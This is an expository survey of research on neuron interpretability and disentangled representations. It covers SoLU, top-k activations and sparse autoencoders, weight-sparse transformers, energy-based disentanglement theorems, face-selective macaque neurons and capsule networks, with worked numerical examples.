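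Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit and in 14% of the sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, a weighted mixture of all the units. Each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. These units have no nonlinear function of their own, so there was less reason to expect meaningful axes than in an MLP. Still, the experiment shows that people readily find a theme in top examples from a single collection.

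Comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones guards against evaluators who see patterns everywhere, since they would see them in both. It does not help if SoLU changes the strongest activations more than the rest. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, which shows only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would predict the neuron's behaviour in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for methods that push strong activations towards a single meaning. They no longer consider the measure a good guide for choosing architectures.

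In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test. They divided each neuron's activations into 11 ranges, from zero to the maximum, and a blinded annotator scored examples from across these ranges. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. These were ReLU neurons in an ordinary one-layer transformer, so the result is not direct evidence about SoLU, but it suggests that the 35% pass rate for ordinary neurons in the 2022 study was generous.

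The same paper argues that sparser activations would not be enough to make neurons monosemantic, even without LayerNorm. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token.

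If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This preference comes from the loss used for language models, which falls as the probability given to the correct token rises. With squared error, both solutions can do equally well. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature.

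### SoLU's standing today

Researchers now mostly treat SoLU as an instructive early attempt. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes it as pushing polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm without really eliminating it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also names the LayerNorm problem as SoLU's main limitation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon.

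SoLU models were useful for testing other interpretability tools. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to develop automatic explanations of neurons, on the grounds that more of its neurons represent a single feature. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that changing the activation function improved the scores of explanations written by GPT-4. But Bricken and colleagues point out that the scoring used a mix of random text and the text that activated each neuron most strongly. For a neuron that rarely fires, this mainly tests whether an explanation distinguishes strong activations from zero, which is also the weakness of the blinded study.

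Other researchers have continued to design transformers for interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents sparse weights as a response to the LayerNorm problem, because they constrain the whole network instead of one activation function. Training repeatedly sets all but the largest weights to zero. When fewer than 1% of the weights remain, each neuron receives input from only a few others, and the circuits (groups of connected components) behind particular abilities become much smaller. But the models perform worse, training takes far more computation, and the benefits are hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) returns to sparse activations and tries to reduce the resources needed for the very wide layers that some of these designs add.

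Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than they seemed in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a standard language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. When the researchers replaced the activations of all but about 200 MLP neurons with their averages, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Previous comparisons had usually measured the MLP after its second matrix, where the axes have no special role. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The experiment measured only the 200 neurons' part in choosing a verb, so each may still respond to unrelated features in other text.

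## Top-k selection: a fixed number of active units

The softmax linear unit weakens the smaller activations in a layer to varying degrees, whereas top-k activation keeps the k largest activations unchanged and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the activations (3, 1, 0, 2) become (3, 0, 0, 2).

Like SoLU, top-k activation favours the aligned code when factors are rarely present together. Suppose k = 1, s1 = 4 and s2 = 0. Top-k leaves the aligned code (4, 0) unchanged. It sets one value of the rotated code (2.83, 2.83) to zero, so a decoder that undoes the rotation returns s1 = 2 and s2 = 2. If both factors are 4, top-k leaves the rotated code (5.66, 0) unchanged but removes a factor from the aligned code.

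The disc always has both a position and a size, so k must be at least 2. If each code has four units, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each coordinate, then k = 2 preserves both codes completely, so training does not favour the aligned one. Top-k activation can help only with factors that are absent from most inputs.

### k-sparse autoencoders

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, made top-k selection the only nonlinearity in an autoencoder. The encoder computes z = Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the input as Wz + b′. Training backpropagates gradients only through the k selected units. Each column of W is the direction in input space that one unit represents, and the columns form a dictionary.

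They also proved a condition under which the selection finds the right units. Suppose the input is a sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, each with a positive strength, and let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions in the dictionary. The k largest activations belong to the right units if

k · μ ≤ (smallest strength) / (2 · largest strength).

With μ = 0.1 and equal strengths, this guarantees success for up to five directions at once. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, the guarantee covers only two.

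The choice of k affects what each unit represents. With 1,000 units trained on MNIST digits, k = 100 produced small local fragments and k = 40 produced longer strokes. At k = 10 the features were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. A classifier trained on the frozen units misclassified 1.54% of digits at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10.

A low k can also leave units unused. Early in training, a few units win on most inputs and receive all the updates, while the others never change, much like the size unit under the Krotov–Hopfield rule. Makhzani and Frey addressed this by starting with k = 100 and lowering it gradually over the first half of training.

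### Dictionaries for finished language models

Interpretability researchers later tried to undo superposition by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of finished language models. These autoencoders usually have many more units than the layer they reconstruct, but only a few are active for any one token.

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, and no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. A wider dictionary can, with one unit per direction. When A is present alone, the three units compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Top-1 selection removes the interference by leaving only A's unit on, at full strength, and the same works for B and C. But if A and B occur together, their units both compute 0.5. With k = 1 one feature disappears, and with k = 2 each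 appears at half strength.

The sparse autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty turns units off but also shrinks the activations that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with top-k selection and trained a dictionary of 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. Unused units were again a problem. Up to 90% stopped activating in some tests, but better initialisation and an extra loss term cut this to 7% in the largest dictionary.

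When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation, so the dictionary missed a good deal of what the model uses. They also point out that even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the units are meaningful, because an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could give every possible activation its own unit and reveal no structure.

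### Splitting, absorption and the wrong k

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a broad unit in a small dictionary becoming several narrower units in a larger one. A unit for punctuation might become separate units for commas and full stops. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the dictionary size they choose.

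Feature absorption is more misleading. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India, which implies Asia. A faithful dictionary would turn on two units for the word "India". If the India unit's direction already includes the Asia direction, one unit is enough, so pressure for sparsity favours this solution. The Asia unit then fires for other Asian countries but not for India, and an observer could not predict this exception from the unit's usual behaviour.

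Shi and colleagues review a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries trained on two language models. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 units improved reconstruction in every design but worsened absorption in all except one, which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes. One proposed remedy, *C²R* (2026), penalises dictionaries that spread one feature over several units.

A poorly chosen k can also corrupt a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. With k = 11, training recovered all the features. With k = 5, it produced units that mixed features which tended to occur together. When both were limited to five active units, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. If fewer units can be active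 than there are features present, a unit that combines parts of several correlated features reconstructs more of the input than a unit that represents only one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when k is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts from it will move away. A k that is too high also mixes features, but many units stay correct, and lowering k later repairs the rest. They concluded from the geometry of dictionaries trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B that k is too low in most commonly used sparse autoencoders.

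High scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that training found the right directions. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze some of a dictionary's weights at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. Written descriptions predicted the activity of these dictionaries' units with a score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. On one test of editing a model's behaviour, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on a different test that required control over a known circuit, so learned directions matter for some purposes.

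### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A sparse autoencoder describes a network that computes with other units. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built top-k selection into the language model itself, so that the selected units do the computing. The design replaces the MLP in each transformer layer with a large pool of neurons and a gating network that chooses among them:

g = top-k(K Q z)

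output = Σ gi · (ai · z) · bi.

Here z is the layer's input. The matrix Q compresses it to 128 numbers, and K turns these into a score for every neuron. The top-k step keeps the k highest scores as gating weights g and sets the others to zero. Each selected neuron i computes ai · z, the dot product of its input direction and z, and adds its output direction bi to the layer's output, scaled by this product and by its gating weight. The dot product does not affect whether the neuron is selected, whereas in SoLU the competing activations are also the values that the layer passes on.

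Scoring every neuron separately would be slow, so the gating network computes two short lists of numbers. Each neuron corresponds to one entry from each list, and its score is the sum of those two entries. With the lists (2, 0.5) and (1, −1), the four neurons get the scores 3, 1, 1.5 and −0.5. If k = 2, the first and third neurons stay active, with gating weights 3 and 1.5.

Schug used k = 8 and ran 16 such pools in parallel in each layer, for a total of 128 active neurons. At the largest size, each pool has 12,544 neurons but needs only two lists of 112 scores, and about 0.06% of the layer's neurons are active for any token.

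Schug compared the design with two standard MLPs and two mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a layer into smaller networks and run only some of them for each token. The comparison used four computing budgets of 10¹⁷, 6 × 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, with models of several sizes trained on the same collection of text at each budget. Schug measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 18 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

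The new layer was competitive at all four budgets, and the paper's abstract describes the result as an improvement. As with SoLU, equal performance makes adoption more likely. But training time can differ even when the number of operations is the same, because current chips are built for dense calculations. The budgets were also small by current standards.

The neurons have no activation function of their own, which is unusual. In models with 1.2 billion parameters at the largest budget, adding one raised the perplexity from 18.19 to between 20.64 and 21.09, depending on the function. Top-k selection apparently provides all the nonlinearity the layer needs. Once the gating weights are fixed, the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, which makes its computation easier to analyse.

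### What the TinyStories study examined

To test interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then recorded the full pattern of gating weights for each token in 128 unseen stories and compared the patterns. In the second layer, the patterns for punctuation marks formed clusters, as did those for forms of "to be", and the patterns for characters' names were close to those for pronouns. In the third layer, the pattern for "dog" was close to those for "cat", "bunny" and "mouse". The patterns closest to that for "wore" belonged to tokens with no apparent connection to it.

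Schug then tested whether the patterns affect what the model predicts. In a prompt such as "The turtle was", the expected next word is "slow". Replacing the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun moderately shifted the prediction towards that noun's adjective. The shift was larger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at "was".

These results all concern groups of neurons, and the study did not test what any single neuron responds to. Two patterns can be similar because they share many neurons, even if each of those neurons also takes part in unrelated patterns.

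The design does not force single neurons to be meaningful. If two neurons are always active together with equal gating weights, their joint contribution is a linear computation. As with the matrices W1 and W2 in the first section, we can then mix their input directions and undo the mixing in their output directions without changing the result. The pair may therefore have a clear function even though each neuron responds to a mixture. Schug found that neurons which share an entry in one of the two lists tend to be active together, although their gating weights generally differ.

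### Sparse weights instead of sparse activity

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between units. Their sparsest models, trained on Python code, have about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also limited activity mildly, allowing one in four activations to be nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task when every other component was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

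One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. If we took the factors to be "double mark present" and "single mark present", these two neurons would be their sum and difference, which is the rotated code. They look disentangled because the natural factors for this task are whether a quotation mark is present and which kind it is.

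The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that the circuits are smaller, but found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model. These are problems with the search method, so they do not show that sparse weights are unhelpful.

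Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that search by testing single weights. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters. To pass, the rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight, on average, in new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training therefore increases the share of weights that a short rule can describe, though most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such description.

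### Do ordinary neurons need this training?

Arora and colleagues, whose circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement was described in the previous section, also compared neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders. When they estimated each unit's influence with an older method, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. With a newer method, the neuron circuits were as small as the autoencoder circuits, and using neurons avoided both training an autoencoder and the errors in its reconstructions.

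They also traced how a Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They sorted 23 of the 257 influential neurons, chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are stronger evidence than circuit size alone because they change the model's output in the way the neurons' descriptions predict.

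These results weaken the case for special training if the aim is to find which parts of a model produce a particular answer. Sparse autoencoders have serious faults, so matching them is a modest achievement, but it removes one reason to train them. Monitoring a model by reading one neuron is different, because that neuron must mean the same thing in every text. Finding a small circuit isn't enough to establish that. For example, under the rotated code, a task that depends only on s1 has a perfectly accurate circuit of two units, but both also respond to s2.

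## Non-negative activity and limited energy: a result about neurons

The softmax linear unit and top-k activation do not help with factors that are always present, such as the disc's position and size. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that covers such factors. It assumes that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy, as is true of biological neurons. Under certain conditions, the code that keeps all the information using the least energy is one in which each neuron responds to at most one factor.

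### The premises and the proof

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The factors are independent. Each has mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range, from −a to a.
- The data are a linear mixture of the factors. Each factor contributes along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular and equally long.
- There are at least as many neurons as factors, and the activity of neuron j is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, zj = Σ Mjk · sk + bj. The constant bj is the neuron's bias.
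- No neuron's activity is ever negative.
- A linear readout reconstructs the data exactly from the neurons, and the sum of its squared weights has a fixed value K. Without this limit, a network could keep saving energy by shrinking its activities and enlarging the readout weights to compensate.

The energy of a code is the average of the sum of its squared activities. In the lowest-energy codes that meet these conditions, each neuron represents at most one factor and each factor is represented by at least one neuron.

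The proof splits each neuron's mean squared activity into its variance and its squared mean. Since the factors have mean zero, the neuron's mean is its bias. Independent factors can all take their worst values for a neuron at once, so the bias must be at least a · Σ |Mjk| to keep the activity from going negative, and a larger bias would waste energy. The neuron's energy is therefore

σ² Σ Mjk² + a² (Σ |Mjk|)² = (σ² + a²) Σ Mjk² + a² Σ |Mjk| |Mjl|,

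where the last sum runs over all pairs of different factors k and l. That sum is zero for a neuron that follows one factor and positive for one that mixes several.

The other term depends only on the neuron's variance. With n factors and mixing directions of length d, the readout keeps the total variance from falling below n²σ²d²/K. A code with one factor per neuron can reach this minimum with no added energy from mixing, so every mixed code uses more energy.

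Suppose s1 and s2 are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so each has variance 1/3. The aligned neurons are s1 + 1 and s2 + 1. Each has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 1, so the code's total energy is 8/3. In the rotated code, (s1 + s2)/√2 and (s1 − s2)/√2 can each fall to −√2, so each neuron needs a bias of √2 to keep its activity non-negative. Each then has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 2, for a total energy of 14/3. The two codes need equally large readout weights, but the rotated one uses 75% more energy.

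### Nonlinear codes escape the theorem

The published version of the theorem did not require the neurons to be linear in the factors. Whittington and colleagues later added this premise, crediting Jacob Zavatone-Veth with finding the error, and gave a counterexample that uses the same two uniform factors. The counterexample splits each rotated value u into a pair of neurons, r(u) and r(−u), where r is the ReLU. One neuron of the pair is always silent, and subtracting the second from the first recovers u. No neuron needs a bias, and the four neurons have a total activity energy of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights.

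Splitting s1 and s2 themselves into pairs also gives an energy of 2/3, the lowest any code can achieve with these readout weights. Energy therefore no longer distinguishes the aligned code from the rotated one. This gap is serious because a layer of ReLU neurons can learn such pairs.

The brain uses pairs like this too. In the retina, ON neurons respond to increases in a signal and OFF neurons to decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) derives when this split saves energy for a single non-negative variable. ON neurons alone are best once the probability that the variable is zero exceeds the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square. For a variable that is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is being zero 3/7 of the time. Splitting therefore saves energy for dense factors such as the disc's position.

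### Tests in trained networks

The theorem does not cover nonlinear codes, so only experiments can show whether its conclusion extends to ordinary networks. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on six independent, uniform factors. They penalised squared activities and squared weights, and used either a ReLU or a penalty on negative activity. They measured each neuron's mutual information with every factor, then scored the neuron by the largest factor's share of the total.

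A linear network with one hidden layer, trained to predict mixtures of the factors from other mixtures, learned separate groups of neurons for the six factors. Removing any one of the constraints produced neurons that mixed factors. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not disentangle the factors, so the ReLU's benefit seems to come from non-negativity. Linear and nonlinear autoencoders gave similar results without labels.

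A network with five hidden ReLU layers separated the factors in every layer when its inputs were linear mixtures of them. When the researchers cubed each input value, only the later layers did. They suggest that a layer has to represent the factors roughly linearly before the energy argument applies. Pixels are not a linear function of the disc's position, so the early layers of an image network would probably not separate the factors either.

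Whittington and colleagues also trained VAEs on Shapes3D, computer-drawn scenes that vary in six factors. Making the average code non-negative and penalising the weights generally gave a higher mutual information gap than a β-VAE, which is a VAE that puts more weight on the KL term. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE improved its score too. They acknowledge that combining non-negativity with a VAE is somewhat awkward, because the Gaussian prior still assigns probability to negative values.

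### Range matters more than independence

The proof uses independence mainly to establish that all the factors can take their worst values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with an exact condition on the data. They studied a linear autoencoder that receives the factors directly and minimises its energy plus a penalty on its squared weights. Shift each factor to have mean zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. For two factors, the best code is disentangled if and only if

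(min(w1·s1 + w2·s2))² + 2·w1·w2·cov(s1, s2) > (w1 · min s1)² + (w2 · min s2)²

for every choice of weights w1 and w2 that are both nonzero, where cov is the covariance. The strength of the weight penalty makes no difference. The left side is large when both factors can reach their extremes together. If every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, the condition always holds, even when the factors are strongly correlated.

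Removing every disc with s1 + s2 below −1 (the small discs towards the left) shows what happens when a combination is missing. The neuron (s1 + s2)/√2 then needs only half its former bias, and the rotated code now uses less energy. The table gives the energy of both codes, using the sign for each neuron that requires less energy.

| Discs in the data | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 2.67 | 4.67 |
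| Corner with both factors low removed | 2.24 | 3.31 |
| All four corners removed, leaving a diamond | 2.33 | 1.33 |

With one corner missing, the fully rotated code still uses more energy than the aligned one, because (s1 − s2)/√2 needs its full bias to stay non-negative for large discs on the far left. But the aligned code no longer uses the least energy. A single mixed neuron, s1 + s2 + 1, uses 1.88, while the lowest-energy pure neurons with the same weights, 1 − s1 and 1 − s2, use 2.24 together.

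One neuron cannot carry both factors separately, so the network does better to keep the two pure neurons, weaken them slightly and add a faint mixed one. If the mixed neuron takes on a tenth of each factor's squared weight, the energy falls by about 0.036, while the sum of the squared readout weights rises from 2 to about 2.02. The energy falls in proportion to the share that the mixed neuron takes on, but the readout sum rises roughly with the square of that share, so a small enough amount of mixing always lowers the total penalty.

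The condition fails only if the missing corner is large enough. It still holds when we cut off a triangle whose two equal sides are 0.7 long, but it fails at 0.75. In the diamond, the rotated code is optimal. There, s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 vary independently, so someone who saw only the data could reasonably call them the factors.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington later extended the condition to inputs that mix the factors linearly along non-perpendicular directions. Overlap between these directions can make the best code mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

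### Removing corners in experiments

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition in linear autoencoders, where removing a single data point turned a disentangled code into a mixed one. A measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict which data sets would produce mixing.

They then tried nonlinear networks. In one task, each image had a single lit pixel, and a ReLU network output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing corners from the joint range of these two outputs made neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than missing corners with the same mutual information. The pattern was similar for a nonlinear autoencoder and for a disentangling method called quantised latent autoencoding, trained on realistic images from the Isaac3D data set.

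Because the code depends on corners, one extremely rare example could in theory determine all of it if reconstruction must be perfect. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the network ignored very improbable points.

The condition may also explain conflicting results about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment with rewards at particular places, the grid cells continued to encode only space, but in another, their firing patterns warped towards the rewards. Whittington and colleagues had reproduced both outcomes in a model that predicts locations and objects. When objects moved between environments, separate neurons encoded space and objects, but when the objects stayed in the same places, the firing patterns of the grid-like neurons warped towards them.

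Independence could not be the full explanation, because reward and position were correlated in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues point out that every combination of reward and position was still possible in the experiment without warping. They trained recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, in a mixture of rooms with fixed and random rewards. The neurons for reward and position stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards.

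Another of their simulations shows how neurons that each encode a single object can be mislabelled as mixed. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons encoding the third responded to both known objects.

### Single neurons in the macaque face area

If brains favour disentangled codes, single neurons should match the units of a disentangled model. Higgins, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), using existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons came from area AM, a part of the visual system that responds strongly to faces. The researchers trained β-VAEs without labels on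 mirror-flipped versions of the same faces.

The main measure, the alignment score, comes from predicting each neuron's firing rate from all of a model's latent units. The score is high when one unit carries most of the weight in the prediction and low when the weight is spread over many. It does not fall if several neurons depend on the same unit.

The β-VAEs scored higher than every comparison model. These included an ordinary autoencoder and VAE, two standard linear methods (principal and independent component analysis), two classifiers trained with labels, and the active appearance model, a largely handcrafted description of faces. A random model with equally sparse weights also scored lower. Across 400 β-VAEs, the alignment score correlated at 0.96 with a separate measure of disentanglement that does not use the neurons.

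Higgins and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random mixtures of the 159 neurons. Alignment fell sharply, so the match depends on the neurons' own axes as well as the information they carry together. In another test, they estimated the units of a β-VAE from 12 matching neurons and used its decoder to reconstruct faces the model had not seen in training. The reconstructions were recognisable, while the ordinary autoencoder needed 30 neurons and the VAE needed 27.

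The match is far from complete. For only about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best active appearance model. The β-VAEs found too few dimensions to describe faces fully, which Higgins and colleagues attribute to the small training set. The meaning of the units was also uncertain. When 300 people chose one of 17 labels for each of 11 units, an average of 32% picked the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. All the photographs showed frontal views in normal lighting without strong expressions, and the sample contained only neurons that strongly preferred faces.

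Higgins and colleagues conclude that the visual system may learn by disentangling. Their data fit this idea but do not show how the neurons acquired their preferences, and the study did not measure energy use. Brains also may not minimise energy as strictly as the theorem requires. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) repeats the argument from energy but notes that some baseline firing, though less efficient, may protect neurons from a build-up of ions.

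Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, found that a disentangled model of faces also predicted human brain activity measured by functional MRI. Human raters could interpret most of the model's latent dimensions. But each point in such a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so the method cannot test whether an individual neuron follows a single factor.

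## Capsule networks: one group of units per object or part

A capsule is a group of units that together signal whether an object or part is present and describe its pose. In this literature, pose covers position, size and orientation, and often properties such as stroke thickness. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, so a strong response from a disc detector cannot also indicate where the disc is. A disc capsule could output three numbers: the probability that a disc is present, and the disc's position s1 and size s2.

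A capsule can represent presence with a separate unit, as in this example, or with the length of its whole vector. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses the length for presence and the direction for pose. This reduces disentanglement, because every value in the capsule shrinks towards zero when the object disappears and so depends on presence as well as pose. If the length stays near 1 whenever a disc is present, a capsule with two values can vary only in angle, so it needs a third value to describe both s1 and s2.

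### Routing by agreement

Sabour and colleagues built a network, usually called CapsNet, to classify MNIST digits. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, produce 1,152 primary capsules of eight values each. Ideally, each capsule describes a fragment such as a stroke. The last layer has ten capsules of 16 values, one for each digit class.

Each primary capsule i predicts the output of each digit capsule j by multiplying its own output ui by a learned matrix Wij. This prediction, pij = Wij · ui, is called a vote. A slanted stroke, for instance, implies a particular position and slant for the 4 it might belong to. The relation between a stroke and its digit stays the same when the digit moves or turns, so a fixed matrix can store it. If several strokes belong to the same 4, their votes for the 4 should match.

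A digit capsule adds up its votes and then squashes the sum:

sj = Σ cij · pij

vj = |sj|² / (1 + |sj|²) · sj / |sj|.

The squashing function keeps the direction of sj but brings its length below 1, so a length of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a length of 2 becomes 0.8. The coupling coefficients cij determine how much of capsule i's output goes to capsule j. For each i, they are the softmax of scores bij over the digit capsules, so they sum to 1. The scores start at zero. After each pass, the network adds the dot product pij · vj to bij, so a vote that agrees with capsule j's output gets more weight in the next pass.

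Suppose lower capsules 1 and 2 vote for higher capsules A and B. Their votes for A agree, but their votes for B point in opposite directions.

| Step | Capsule A | Capsule B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote from capsule 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Vote from capsule 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Sum with all coefficients at 0.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Output after squashing | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| Agreement with capsule 1's vote | 1.6 | 0.4 |
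| Agreement with capsule 2's vote | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| New coefficient for capsule 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| New coefficient for capsule 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Length of output in the next pass | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Higher capsules compete for the output of each lower one, whereas in the Krotov–Hopfield rule single units compete to learn from an input. CapsNet restarts the routing for each image and normally runs three passes. Backpropagation trains the matrices.

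Training minimises two losses. The margin loss for digit class k is

max(0, 0.9 − |vk|)² if the digit is present, and 0.5 · max(0, |vk| − 0.1)² if it is absent.

For the reconstruction loss, the network sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero. A decoder redraws the digit from the 16 remaining values, and the loss is the squared difference from the original picture, multiplied by 0.0005. Both losses depend on the class labels, which determine which capsules should be long in the first loss and which capsule to keep in the reconstruction loss. CapsNet therefore learns the digit classes with supervision, and only the pose values, which have no labels, are learned without it.

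### Results on digits

CapsNet with three routing passes misclassified 0.25% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network with four times as many parameters. A single pass uses equal coefficients, so it serves as a control without routing by agreement, and its error was 0.29%. Routing did not help without the reconstruction loss, where the error was 0.34% with one pass and 0.35% with three.

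Routing mattered more when digits overlapped. Sabour and colleagues overlaid pairs of different digits so that their bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. CapsNet's error was 5.2% with three routing passes and 7.5% with one, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. The decoder could also redraw the two digits separately.

A third test used affNIST, a set of MNIST digits with small random rotations, shears, shifts and changes of scale. The networks had trained only on ordinary digits placed at random positions. CapsNet classified 79% of the affNIST digits correctly and the convolutional network 66%.

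Sabour and colleagues reported an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, by combining seven networks. In *An Effective Hit-or-Miss Layer Favoring Feature Interpretation as Learned Prototypes Deformations*, Deliège, Cioppa and Van Droogenbroeck (2019) list three reproductions with much higher errors, between 27% and 32%, and doubt that combining such networks would close the gap.

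### What the values in a capsule represent

To find out what the pose values encode, Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 values at a time, by up to 0.25 in either direction, and had the decoder redraw the digit. One value almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness or a single part of the digit. In the capsule for 6, separate values controlled the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop. But some values controlled a combination of factors, such as scale and thickness or width and position.

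The two losses do not rule out such mixtures. Suppose we replace every matrix Wij leading to one digit capsule with R · Wij, where R is any rotation of the 16 values. All the votes for that capsule rotate together, and so does their sum. Squashing depends only on length, and the dot products that measure agreement stay the same, so the routing does not change. The capsule's length and the margin loss also stay the same, and the first layer of the decoder can undo R. A disc capsule therefore has the same loss whether it holds the aligned code or the rotated one. If some values do line up with factors, the cause must be the initial weights or the optimiser.

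Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, tested the opposite direction, from factor to values. They rotated, shifted, resized or sheared a digit in steps and measured each of the 16 values' share of the resulting variance. Their score is the KL divergence between these shares and a uniform distribution. The score would be ln 16, about 2.77, if only one value changed. CapsNet scored between 0.002 and 0.046 on the six transformations. The highest score, 0.046, is equivalent to spreading the variance evenly over about 15 of the 16 values.

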